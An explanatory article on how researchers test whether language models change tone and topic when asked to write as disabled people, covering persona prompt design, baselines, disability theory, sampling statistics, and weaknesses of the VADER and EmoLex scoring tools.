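# Whether language models change their wording when asked to simulate a disabled person

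## Asking a language model to speak as a disabled person

A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in the voice of almost anyone a user names. Researchers use this ability to study how these models depict social groups. To study disability, they usually ask a model to write one text as a disabled person and another as "a person", then compare the mood, vocabulary and subject of the two.

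*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) includes social media posts that language models wrote while posing as disabled people and as people with no stated disability. Posing as a blind user, GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, wrote, "my journey has had its challenges, it has also opened up incredible experiences". Posing as "a person", it described a pleasant day: "I started my morning with a strong cup of espresso and some journaling".

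One post mentions a journey and the other mentions coffee, but two posts prove nothing. Each prompt also set a topic, and Bombieri and colleagues do not print the topics beside the excerpts. A request to share one's experiences would produce a different text from a request to describe one's day, whoever the writer was supposed to be. The pair does illustrate the question of whether mentioning blindness by itself changes what the simulated person talks about, and in what tone.

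### How a persona prompt works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The program running the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the post is complete. The probabilities come from training. The longest stage adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it predicts the next token in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers then use examples and ratings of good answers to shape the model's politeness, tone and refusals.

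A language model generates each word based on all the text before it, so a single phrase in the instruction can change the whole answer. After "Imagine you are a person with blindness", the word "braille" presumably becomes more probable, which is reasonable. But words with no particular connection to sight may also become more or less probable, and each word added to the text changes the probabilities for the next. The choice of words is also partly random, so the same instruction produces a different post each time. Researchers therefore compare collections of posts.

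When a language model is asked to describe its morning as a blind person, it draws the details from patterns in its training text, without consulting a blind person or having had such a morning itself. That text includes writing by blind people and what others have written about them.

A persona prompt tells a model to write or answer as a given kind of person. A "disabled persona" is the person simulated when the prompt names a disability, and a "generic person" is the one simulated when the prompt says only "a person". Bombieri and colleagues describe their personas in a few words. Other developers use much more detail, assuming that a fuller description makes the imitation more faithful. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) describes one collection that gives its personas 22 traits and another with hundreds of attributes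 and life stories approaching a megabyte of text.

### What people use simulated people for

People use language models to simulate survey respondents mostly to save money. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that a survey can take months and cost thousands of dollars, while a language model can produce survey-style answers in minutes for the price of a few calls. They call these simulated respondents "synthetic users". Product teams ask them which features to build first, marketers test messages on them, and policy analysts use them to guess how a population might react before anyone commits resources. Simulating respondents has also become common practice in computational social science, according to Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. Whether and when they can safely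 replace real respondents is still disputed, and Chen and colleagues argue that synthetic users should be validated for the decision at hand before anyone treats them as a source of evidence.

Simulated people are also used to test products. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list systems in which software agents, each with a persona, click through live web pages so that a company can compare two designs before real visitors see either. Other simulated users supply clicks and ratings to test a recommendation system.

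Long before language models, designers used personas, fictional users with goals and habits, to keep in mind whom they were designing for. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works with Persona-L, a system that lets designers chat with such characters. A designer picks an age, a gender, an occupation, a condition and a theme such as employment, then selects abilities, barriers and supports. For each reply, the system retrieves relevant material from a store of publicly available, real-world accounts and passes it to the language model, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. These personas are appealing when a design team seldom meets members of the group being simulated, but they can also reproduce stereotypes, so Wu and colleagues added a component that flags sentences it classifies as stereotyped.

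Novelists and game writers can use the same kind of instruction to draft a character's dialogue. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe developers using large sets of synthetic personas to generate training data, or to supply the preferences and judgements that human raters would otherwise give during post-training. If those personas are distorted, the distortion could carry over to later models.

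Much of the risk for disabled people is that simulations will replace them. A firm that has asked a simulated blind customer about its website may feel no need to ask a real one. If the simulated customer talks mostly about gratitude and community, the firm won't learn that screen readers can't detect its checkout button.

### Two models of disability

Whether a simulated post misrepresents disability depends partly on how one understands disability. Two rival accounts, the medical model and the social model, have dominated academic debate on this since the 1970s ("model" here means a general explanation, not software).

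The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry describes the medical model as explaining disabled people's disadvantages by the condition of their bodies and minds. Under this model, a blind passenger misses a platform change because of blindness. The social model explains the disadvantages by the relation between people and their surroundings, so the passenger misses the change because the station showed it on a screen without announcing it.

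An influential early statement of the social model came from the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a British organisation of disabled people. In November 1975 its members met the Disability Alliance, a federation that campaigned chiefly for better incomes, and the two groups published a summary of the meeting, with commentaries, as *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976). "It is society which disables physically impaired people", the Union declared. Its speakers welcomed more money, but they regarded poverty as a symptom of exclusion from education, work, transport and housing, and thought a campaign against poverty alone would fail. Their argument depends on distinguishing impairment, which is the condition itself, such as the loss of sight, from disability, which is the disadvantage that society adds to it.

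Few people openly defend the medical model, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy many doctors and philosophers adopt it without noticing. The social model now prevails in legislation and the social sciences, but its stronger versions have drawn heavy criticism. Some critics object that it plays down the impairment, since chronic pain, for example, persists even in a fully accessible building. Defenders reply that this was always consistent with the model, which only reserves the word "disability" for the part that society causes. The original statement of the model also covered only physical impairments, whereas studies of language models often include autism and depression, where it is arguably harder to separate the effects of the condition from those of the surroundings.

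John Swain and Sally French put forward another model, the affirmative model, in 2000. They hold that disability is a different way of living, with advantages as well as drawbacks, and that neither personal tragedy nor social injustice sums it up. When a disabled persona in a simulated post says it is proud, a reader cannot tell from that word alone whether the sentence is a cliché or a position that many disabled people hold.

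### Tragedy and inspiration

*Disabling Imagery and the Media* (Barnes, 1992), a report for the British Council of Organisations of Disabled People, catalogued the recurring types of disabled character in popular culture, two of which are relevant to the excerpts above. In the tragic portrayal, the disabled person is "pitiable and pathetic" and is often there to show someone else's kindness. Examples include Tiny Tim in Dickens, the child in a charity telethon and the patient waiting for a cure.

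In the inspirational portrayal, which Barnes calls the "super cripple", either a disabled character has a near-magical compensating gift, like the superhuman hearing of the blind television detective Longstreet, or people heap praise on a disabled person for something ordinary. Disabled writers objected early on to both the pitying and the inspirational portrayals. Barnes quotes Paul Hunt, who in 1966 was already tired of being a "pitiable object" for fundraisers and one of the "wonderfully courageous examples to the world".

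The best-known attack on the inspirational version is *I'm not your inspiration, thank you very much!*, a talk that the Australian comedian and disability advocate Stella Young gave at TEDxSydney in April 2014. When Young was 15, a neighbour wanted to nominate her for a community achievement award, and her parents pointed out that she had not achieved anything. Years later, Young was twenty minutes into teaching a lesson on defamation law when a pupil asked when her speech would start. The pupil had met wheelchair users only as motivational speakers. Young called inspirational images of disabled people "inspiration porn". She used the word "porn" because the images turn one group of people into objects for the benefit of another. For example, a viewer looks at a child running on prosthetic legs and thinks that their own life could be worse.

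Cryer, a British civil servant with cerebral palsy and epilepsy, writes in *Disability and the media* (2021) that Stella Young coined the phrase "inspiration porn" in 2012, before she gave her talk. The Disability Visibility Project introduced excerpts from the talk in *Stella Young, Inspiration Porn, and the Objectification of Disabled People* (2014) by saying that the practice itself was nothing new to disabled people.

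Young's complaint was political as well as personal. If the problem is a bad attitude, disabled people are the ones who have to fix it, by adopting a better one. Young answered with the social model, arguing that smiling at a flight of stairs has never turned it into a ramp. She objected to applause for getting out of bed, not to admiration as such. She admired the disabled people who taught her to pick things up with barbecue tongs and to charge a phone from a wheelchair battery.

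"Inspiration narrative" is a more neutral name for a portrayal of disabled people as admirable for overcoming disability, or merely for living with it. Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that one person may enjoy being presented as a model of resilience while another finds it disrespectful to the pain they endure. Counting cheerful words cannot settle that disagreement.

### Stereotypes and the harm in a portrayal

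In psychology, a stereotype is a mental structure. Wu and colleagues use Hilton and von Hippel's definition, in which it contains a perceiver's "knowledge, beliefs, and expectations about a human group". A stereotype can be descriptive, about how members of the group are, or prescriptive, about how they ought to be. The word needs some care when applied to a language model, because a set of generated posts is not a perceiver with beliefs. Researchers can observe a generalisation about a group that recurs in the text, but they need separate tests to decide when a difference in wording amounts to one.

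A stereotype can be flattering. People with Down syndrome have a reputation for being cheerful and affectionate, and Wu and colleagues note that this reputation coexists with reluctance to have children with Down syndrome in ordinary classrooms. Such praise requires no effort from those who give it, and it limits which moods people with Down syndrome are allowed to show.

Fairness researchers call it a representational harm when a portrayal damages a group's standing, whether by demeaning the group, reducing its members to a type, or leaving out parts of their lives. They usually contrast this with allocative harm, in which a system withholds something, as when software ranks a job applicant lower for mentioning a disability. Representational harm is more diffuse than allocative harm, which has an identifiable victim and can often be quantified. The argument that representational harm matters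 rests on its effect on audiences. Barnes made that argument about television and newspapers, holding that people learn about disability largely from the media and carry what they learn into schools, workplaces and public services, but conceding that the strength of the influence was disputed. A single post about somebody's journey does little harm, so the concern is with a system that produces the same post for very many users.

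### Writing as, writing about and replying to

Studies of disability and language models use several tasks that are easy to confuse. In some, the model writes as a disabled person, following an instruction such as "Imagine you are a person with deafness", and produces a first-person text. In others, it writes about a disabled person, for example in a short third-person biography of a deaf teacher. In a third kind, a user mentions being deaf and asks for advice on a job interview, and the model answers as an assistant.

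Even specialists do not always distinguish writing as a disabled person from related tasks. Bombieri and colleagues ask in one of their research questions whether models change their language when "describing" disabled people, although their prompts call for posts in which the simulated person speaks. Persona-L is also hard to classify because its users hold a conversation, which looks like replying. But it answers in the voice of a character with Down syndrome, so the task is writing as a disabled person.

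The difference affects what a word means. Suppose all three texts use "brave". In the biography, it is the narrator's judgement of someone else, which is what Young complained about. In the assistant's reply, it may be a clumsy attempt to be polite to the reader. In the first-person post, the simulated deaf person claims bravery for themselves, and a reader may take that as testimony about how deaf people see their lives. A model could do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so a finding about advice to disabled users may not apply to simulated ones. The main subject here is writing as a disabled person, and the other two tasks serve as comparison.

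## Choosing the two prompts to compare

The usual experiment on simulated disability uses two prompts that differ in only one phrase. A researcher sends a model the prompt "Imagine you are a person with blindness. Write a social media post introducing yourself", then sends it again with "a person" in place of "a person with blindness". The researcher repeats both prompts many times with the same model and settings. If the two sets of posts differ by more than chance would explain, the changed phrase caused the difference.

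However, a researcher can vary a trait such as blindness only by changing words in the prompt, and those words may have effects of their own. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes every edit of this kind as a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. "A person with blindness" is an unusual way to describe someone, and "a blind person" might lead to different posts. If it does, any claim about the effect of blindness on the output has to specify the wording used.

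Changing one phrase can also change what a model assumes about details the prompt never mentions. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) gives the example of raising a product's price from $5 to $8 in a prompt. The researcher wants to isolate the effect of that price, but the model may answer as if prices had risen across the market. Mentioning a disability can have similar side effects. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), researchers had eight models guess a user's gender, class, education, cultural background and locality, with and without a mention of disability, and the guesses changed substantially. A simulated blind person may therefore differ from a simulated "person" in schooling and income as well as in sight, and any of these differences could alter a post.

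This is a problem only for some research questions. In a study of how a model portrays blind people, an assumed low income is part of the portrayal and belongs in the result. To test whether the tone changes for someone whose life is otherwise the same, the researcher has to specify the other details, for example by making both personas 35-year-old accountants in Leeds. Even this is only a partial solution. According to *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), adding facts to a prompt does more than hold those facts constant, because the longer prompt can still be interpreted in more than one way.

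### Markedness and the choice of baseline

Comparing a disabled persona with "a person" rests on the linguistic idea of markedness. A grammatical form is marked when it carries an explicit addition, as when -s is added to "dog" to make the plural "dogs". *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) traces how Lévi-Strauss took the idea beyond grammar and how Waugh applied it to gender and race in 1982. American texts often mention the race of people who are not White but usually omit it for White people. Disability seems to follow the same pattern, since a newspaper may mention that a teacher is deaf but rarely that a teacher is hearing.

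In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues compare marked groups with unmarked ones. They treat White people and men as unmarked but still name them in the prompts, as in "a white man". Bombieri and colleagues also compare a marked group with an unmarked one, but they leave the comparison person's group unstated.

If the baseline prompt is "a person", the experiment measures the effect of adding a disability to a description that specifies nothing else. Part of that effect may come from adding any label at all. A model told to introduce itself as a left-handed person would probably write about left-handedness, because the prompt offers little else to write about. The baseline is also not neutral. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) points out that English speakers often use "person" as if it meant a man, that language models reproduce this habit, and that their default perspective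 also tends to be Western and white.

Using "an able-bodied person" as the baseline avoids comparing a labelled person with an unlabelled one. But few people introduce themselves as able-bodied, so the baseline posts may be odd too. The term is also a poor opposite for autism or depression. "A person with no disabilities" covers every condition, but it mentions disability in the prompt that was supposed to be free of it. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2025) gave this persona, among others, to seven models in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* For blindness, "a sighted person" is better.

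Asking a chatbot to write as "a human" mainly tells it not to write as a chatbot. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), a study of reasoning, used "human", "average human" and no persona as separate baselines, alongside an able-bodied persona. ChatGPT-3.5 was about as accurate with the "human" persona as with no persona. That result does not carry over to social media posts, because an exam question has the same right answer whoever answers it. Without a persona, a chatbot may well introduce itself as an AI model, and the experiment then compares a simulated blind person with an AI model. The no-persona baseline suits a developer who wants to know how much any role changes a model's ordinary style.

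Leaving disability unmentioned is also different from denying it. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) uses job candidate profiles that differ only in their answer to a disability question, which is "yes", "no" or "prefer not to answer". Declining to answer is still informative, so a profile from a form without the question would be closer to the prompt "a person".

A further baseline is how much the output changes when a prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning. Luz de Araujo and Roth measured this with 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant", such as "proficient sidekick". Their 162 ordinary personas produced more varied results than the paraphrases in every evaluation, so personas have an effect beyond that of rewording. Near-synonyms could still produce very different results. Gemma-7b, a small Google model, refused to answer 28.73% of the time as a "black person"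 and 3.00% of the time as an "african american person". An experiment on disability needs the same kind of check, such as comparing "a person" with "someone".

### Labels and cues

"A person with a disability" leaves the model to pick the disability or stay vague, so the posts show what it associates with the whole category. "A person with deafness" is more specific, but it also brings in words particular to deafness, such as "captions". Bombieri and colleagues used the broad label and five specific conditions. An average over all six depends on which conditions were chosen. Depression is hard to average with the others because low mood is part of what defines it, so a gloomy post from that persona means something different from a gloomy post from a deaf one. Researchers should report each condition separately as well as the average.

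A prompt can also convey a trait without naming it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares explicit labels with first names, dialect and earlier conversations, and finds that the conclusions depend on which cue is used. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) covers six cues and separates a label in the user's message from the same label in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Both papers concern how models treat their users, which is the replying task, but the same caution applies when a model writes as someone. Disability is harder to convey indirectly because no first name signals blindness. The prompt would have to include a detail such as a guide dog, which would then turn up in the post.

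### Names and interviews

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested the cue and the point of view together. They began with 47 papers that simulated people with language models and sorted the prompts by how they assigned the role:

- Thirty papers assigned it directly, as in "You are a Hispanic woman".
- Fourteen used the third person, as in "Think of a Hispanic woman".
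- Four used an interview, in which the prompt already contains questions and answers that establish who is speaking, and the model supplies the next answer.

The papers also differed in how they conveyed race and gender. Most used a plain descriptor, some used categories like those on a form ("a person of gender 'female'"), and four used names, such as Ms. Hernandez.

Lutz and colleagues combined the three role formats with the three cues to make nine types of prompt. They wrote each type in two phrasings and applied it to 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. Their groups did not include disability. Five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, 100 for each prompt. For prompts that used names, the 100 consisted of ten responses for each of ten surnames. The models also answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys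 in the role of eight of the groups.

To measure stereotyping, the researchers deleted words that repeated the prompt and counted "marked words", those significantly more common in one group's texts than in the texts of White or male personas. Surnames produced fewer marked words than plain descriptors in every model, with average reductions ranging from about 4 words in the smallest OLMo model to 19 in Gemma. The interview format lowered the count by 3.5 to 15 words compared with a direct instruction. Switching from a direct instruction to the third person raised the count in one model, lowered it in another and did not change it significantly in the other three.

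Marked words are not always stereotypes, so Lutz and colleagues also looked for words that earlier research had linked to particular stereotypes. These included "resilience" for Black personas, "heritage" for all personas who were not White, "faith" for Middle Eastern personas and "identity" for nonbinary ones. Surnames and interviews each significantly lowered the share of self-descriptions containing such words, for every model and every stereotype. The format could also change the language of the answer. Although all the prompts were in English, the larger OLMo model wrote 72% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in another language when given a direct instruction and a plain descriptor. It wrote all of them in English when the prompt used a surname or an interview instead.

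The interview format made models more likely to drop the role and answer as an AI, and Gemma did so every time for some combinations of prompt and group. The researchers removed those answers before measuring anything, so parts of Gemma's result rest on few texts. Models also sometimes misread the surnames. One portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a surname meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. A surname is also a weaker signal than a label, so some of the drop in stereotypes may only mean that the group had less influence on the text. The survey answers are some evidence against this, because surnames did not significantly worsen the match with real groups' opinions in four of the five models, and interviews improved it in four.

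Only the interview format can be applied directly to disability. A prompt could include an earlier question about disability with the answer "I'm blind", then ask for the post. Lutz and colleagues expect their findings about role formats to be adaptable to other categories, but their experiment covered race and gender, so it can't show that the findings hold for blindness.

### Open, specific and rewritten tasks

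Bombieri and colleagues kept their tasks open because they feared that detail would steer the models towards particular topics. *CoMPosT* gives a reason to include specific tasks too. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write online forum comments as 15 personas, none of them disabled. Each topic had a general version, such as cars, and a specific one, such as overcoming a fear of driving. They scored each text for exaggeration. A score near 0 means the text resembles what GPT-4 writes on the topic as "a person", and a score near 1 means it resembles what GPT-4 writes as the persona when the prompt gives no topic.

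General topics produced more exaggeration than specific ones, and health produced the most. The exaggeration score fell as the researchers narrowed the health topic through five levels of detail. On the broad topic of computers and electronics, the nonbinary persona wrote about identity while "a person" wrote about computers. An open task is a good way to find out what a model brings up unprompted when given a label, but a poor guide to how a simulated blind customer would review a kettle. A test that includes both open and specific tasks can distinguish between the two behaviors.

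Whatever the task, its wording has to be the same in both prompts. This is easy to get wrong. One prompt in the 2026 experiment mentions "your disability" where its counterpart has "your status", so two phrases change at once.

Another way to hold the subject fixed is to have the model rewrite an existing text for a disabled person, as some studies do with biographies. The two versions then match almost sentence by sentence, so a missing adjective is easy to spot. But rewriting shows only what a model edits, so it cannot show, for example, that a simulated deaf person never mentions work when free to choose the topic.

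### Why sixty posts are not sixty observations

Temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely words. If "coffee" is four times as probable as "tea" at temperature 1, it is sixteen times as probable at 0.5 and twice as probable at 2. At 0 the program always takes the most likely word. Bombieri and colleagues used 1 to get varied posts. Temperature 0 yields one typical post and hides the range of posts the model could write, and it does not guarantee the same post every time. Gupta and colleagues saw scores vary between runs at temperature 0, and Lin attributes such variation to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, changes in the provider's equipment and unannounced updates to the model.

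Repeating a prompt makes the average result more precise but not more general. Suppose a researcher collects sixty posts in which "a person" shares the day's activities. Each post is a separate random draw, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) allows that such draws may be independent once the prompt and settings are fixed. But unlike sixty survey respondents, who each have their own life, the posts all share whatever is peculiar to that prompt. For example, the word "activities" may lead the model to mention morning runs and coffee. The sixty posts would measure that tendency precisely, but they would not show how the model responds to a different task.

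Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of outputs per prompt, and *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between prompts. Dividing the total number of outputs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, reports 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, with an intraclass correlation of 0.171. The design effect was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the published margins of error were roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

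The 2026 experiment collected 360 disability posts and 360 generic posts from each model. The disability posts came from 36 prompts, with ten posts per prompt, and the generic posts came from 6 prompts, with sixty per prompt. If the same correlation of 0.171 applied here, the disability posts would be equivalent to about 142 independent observations and the generic posts to about 32. These estimates are rough because the real correlation could be higher or lower. The figure of 142 may also be too high, since the 36 disability prompts share six tasks.

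Grouping the analysis by prompt changes how confident we can be in a difference, but not the estimated size of that difference. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) includes a check that groups errors by survey question and by the biography in the prompt. The estimates stayed the same and the main conclusions held. A large gap between disabled and generic personas would probably hold too, but a small one might not.

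The best remedy is to write more prompts and repeat each one less. Paraphrases protect against a fluke of wording, but they add less independent evidence than new tasks do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs as one cluster because they share a topic and difficulty. The analyst can average within each cluster first or use clustered standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes these as a sliding scale, from counting a cluster as one observation when its scores are perfectly correlated to counting each output separately when they are uncorrelated. Lin warns that ordinary clustered standard errors can still understate the error when there are fewer than about 20 clusters.

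### A fair test, step by step

Suppose the question is whether blindness changes the tone of a simulated post.

1. Choose the main baseline before generating anything. "A person" shows what blindness adds to an unspecified individual. Add "a sighted person" as a second baseline, to see whether the difference remains when both sides carry a label.
2. Word each persona in three ways, for example "a blind person", "a person who is blind" and "a person with blindness", and do the same for the baselines. The gaps between wordings of one persona show how much the phrasing matters by itself.
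3. Write 30 tasks that mention neither sight nor disability. Include open ones, such as introducing oneself, and narrow ones, such as complaining about a late parcel. Use the same tasks for every persona.
4. Record the exact model version and the date, set the temperature to 1 and start a new conversation for every post. Ten posts for each combination of task and wording make 2,700 posts per model.
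5. Name one or two main measures in advance and treat everything else as exploratory, as Lin advises. Count refusals and posts written as an AI separately for each persona, because removing more of them from one side could distort the comparison.
6. For each task, average the 30 posts by the blind persona, average the 30 by the generic person, and subtract. Analyse the 30 differences instead of the individual posts. Their average is the estimated effect, and their spread gives the margin of error.
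7. Repeat the test on other models and report each one separately. A handful of models is too few to support a claim about language models in general.

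## Scoring sentiment and emotion

A test like this produces hundreds or thousands of posts, which most studies score with ready-made software. Bombieri and colleagues used VADER for overall sentiment, a word list called EmoLex for particular emotions, and a classifier that looks for signs of depression. Other studies of disability add a score called regard, which measures the attitude a text shows towards a group. VADER and EmoLex have known faults that matter a good deal here, because some of them depend on whether a text mentions disability.

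### How VADER computes a score

In *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) describe a program that gives a text a sentiment score between −1 and +1. It uses a lexicon of just over 7,500 words, emoticons and slang terms. To build the lexicon, they collected more than 9,000 candidates and had ten paid raters score each one, out of context, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept an item if its average was not zero and the raters roughly agreed. "Okay" averaged 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Words missing from the lexicon add nothing to a text's score.

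The program then adjusts the ratings for context. Two experts had read 800 tweets to find out which features of a sentence strengthen or reverse a feeling, and experiments with paid raters showed how large most of the effects were. A widely used version of the program, which Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, adapted for a Python library called the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), applies these rules:

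- A negating word such as "not" or "never" among the three words before a rated word multiplies the rating by −0.74. "Not good" therefore counts as −1.41, which is milder than "horrible".
- "Very", "extremely" and similar words strengthen the rating by 0.293, or slightly less if they stand two or three words away. "Slightly" and "somewhat" weaken it by the same amount.
- Capital letters strengthen a rated word by 0.733, provided that the rest of the text is not in capitals too.
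- Each exclamation mark strengthens the total by 0.292, up to a limit of four marks.
- The word "but" halves every rating before it and multiplies every rating after it by 1.5.

The program adds everything up to get a net word score, *x*, and squeezes it into the range from −1 to +1:

$$S = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 15}}$$

"The book was good" has one rated word, so *x* is 1.9 and the score is 1.9/√(1.9² + 15), or 0.44. This matches the value in *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*, the program's page on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. The constant 15 approximates the largest value the developers expected.

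Researchers usually call a text positive if it scores above 0.05, negative if it scores below −0.05, and neutral in between. Word scores that add up to about 0.2 are enough to make a text positive, and a single "okay" scores 0.23. Hardly any text of a couple of hundred words is neutral by this standard, and Bombieri and colleagues found only two neutral posts in their collection. Another documentation page, vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, puts the cut-offs at ±0.5, perhaps by mistake, which would make "The book was good" neutral. The cut-offs are a convention, so if a study reports only the share of positive posts, its result depends on which cut-offs it uses.

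Even single sentences can be scored wrongly. "At least it isn't a horrible book" scores 0.43, almost as much as "The book was good", because a negated "horrible" counts as +1.85. The list of negating words also includes "without" and "despite", so "despite the horrible weather" adds 1.85 to a text. This is a problem for research on disability, because stories about overcoming something are likely to use "despite", and each use can make a hardship count as positive.

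VADER has two more quirks that affect longer texts, at least in the NLTK version. It applies the "but" rule only once, at the first "but" in the text. If that word is in the second sentence of a post, every later rating in the post is multiplied by 1.5. VADER also scores every appearance of a repeated word using the context of the first. In "The mornings were not good. The evenings were good", it finds "not" before the first "good" and reverses both. The result is −0.59, whereas scoring each "good" in its own context would give 0.13. A simulated post that moves from hardship to acceptance is likely to repeat words in this way. Studies should therefore state which version of VADER they used.

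### Why long cheerful posts all score alike

The formula flattens out as the net word score grows:

| Net word score | Sentiment score |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 0.995 |

Raising a text's net word score from 2 to 5 raises its VADER sentiment score by 0.33, but going from 10 to 20 adds only 0.05. The sentiment score saturates quickly. In the examples on PyPI, "VADER is smart, handsome, and funny" already scores 0.83, and a version with capitals, intensifiers and three exclamation marks reaches only 0.95. A chatty post of ten or fifteen sentences can easily contain seven uses of "great" or its equivalent, for a net word score above 20. Its sentiment score will then be almost the same as that of an even happier post.

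Sorting posts into positive and negative hides how positive they are. A lukewarm post with a net word score of 0.3 and an ecstatic one with a score of 40 both count as positive. Even if nearly all the posts by disabled and generic personas are positive, as in the 2026 experiment, the two groups may differ a lot in tone.

Length also affects the sentiment score, because the program adds up the scores of individual words without dividing by the number of words. In that experiment, the disabled personas' posts averaged 238 tokens, against 178 for the generic personas. At an equal density of cheerful words, the longer posts would score higher. Li, Kamaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models*, asked three models for self-descriptions of three sentences and stories of five or six. The average VADER score was 0.62 for the self-descriptions and 0.82 for the stories,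 and the stories scored higher with every model. Length probably explains part of that gap, but the stories were also about someone completing a task, and such stories tend to end well.

The good results that made VADER popular don't contradict any of this, because they came from short texts. Hutto and Gilbert compared its scores for about 4,200 tweets with the average judgement of 20 people. The correlation was 0.881, about the same as for an individual human rater (0.888). In sorting the tweets into positive, negative and neutral, VADER scored 0.96 on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses, while individual raters scored 0.84. The other test material consisted of sentence-length snippets from film reviews, product reviews and newspaper editorials. Hutto and Gilbert did not validate the program on whole posts of the length that language models tend to write.

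The usual remedy is to score each sentence separately and average the scores, and PyPI's page recommends splitting up longer texts. In *Exploring the Negativity of Black Mirror with VADER*, the blogger piocalderon switched to scoring sentences because the subtitles of whole television episodes scored close to −1 or +1.

Averaging sentence scores can separate posts that get almost the same score when scored whole. In a made-up example, one post has ten sentences with one "good" in each, and another has ten with one "great" in each. The posts score 0.98 and 0.99 when scored whole, but their sentence scores average 0.44 and 0.62. However, averaging also pulls a post full of factual sentences towards zero, even if its one emotional sentence is the main point. Reporting the net word score per hundred words as well would be an easy check.

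### EmoLex and the emotion share

A sentiment score cannot distinguish an angry post from a frightened one. To tell them apart, Bombieri and colleagues used the NRC Word-Emotion Association Lexicon, or EmoLex. Mohammad and Turney (2013), in *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, built it by paying many people online to say which emotions go with which words. They used eight emotions from the psychologist Robert Plutchik: joy, sadness, anger, fear, trust, disgust, surprise and anticipation. They liked that the list isn't mostly negative, though they did not think these eight more fundamental than other sets. Their annotators agreed with each other much more often when asked whether a word was *associated* with an emotion than when asked whether it *evoked* one.

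That choice of question affects what the tags mean. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons*, distinguishes words that denote an emotion from words that only connote it. For example, "dejected" means sad, while "failure" only has sad associations, and a yes-or-no tag cannot record this difference.

Words with several meanings cause further trouble. According to *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), the annotators tagged about 25,000 word senses, and the word-level version, with about 14,000 entries, gives each word every emotion that belongs to any of its senses. Bombieri and colleagues kept "cane" when they filtered their results for emotion words. The word may well have passed the filter because schoolmasters used canes for beatings, even though a blind person's cane is not an emotional object. Some entries are hard to defend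 under any sense. ISLRN's *NRC Emotion Lexicon*, a catalogue entry for a corrected version, lists "stone" tagged with anger, "mountain" with anticipation, and "lesbian" with disgust and sadness.

To score a post, the researcher counts the words that EmoLex links to a given emotion and divides by the number of words that it links to any emotion. For emotion *e* and post *i*:

$$p_{e,i} = \frac{w_{e,i}}{w_i}$$

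This is the emotion share. The score for a whole collection of *N* posts is the plain average of the shares:

$$\bar{p}_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{e,i}$$

If a post has 20 emotion-linked words and EmoLex tags 2 of them with sadness, the post's sadness share is 10%. A word with several tags counts towards each of its emotions, so a post's eight shares can add up to more than 100%. Every post has equal weight in the average, including one with only three emotion-linked words.

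Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores negation and sentence structure, so "I am not happy" counts towards joy just as "I am happy" does. With enough posts, such errors may not matter much to a comparison if both personas negate their feelings about equally often. Errors that affect one persona more than the other are more serious.

### When the label itself counts as sadness

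A post by a simulated blind person will probably contain the word "blind" or "blindness", because the prompt mentions blindness. These are label words, meaning words that name the persona's condition. If EmoLex tags a label word with an emotion, the disabled persona's score for that emotion rises each time the persona uses the word.

Bombieri and colleagues kept only words tagged with an emotion, and "disability", "blindness", "cerebral", "palsy" and "depression" all passed this filter. Their lists do not show which emotions the words were tagged with, but sadness is a reasonable guess for most of them.

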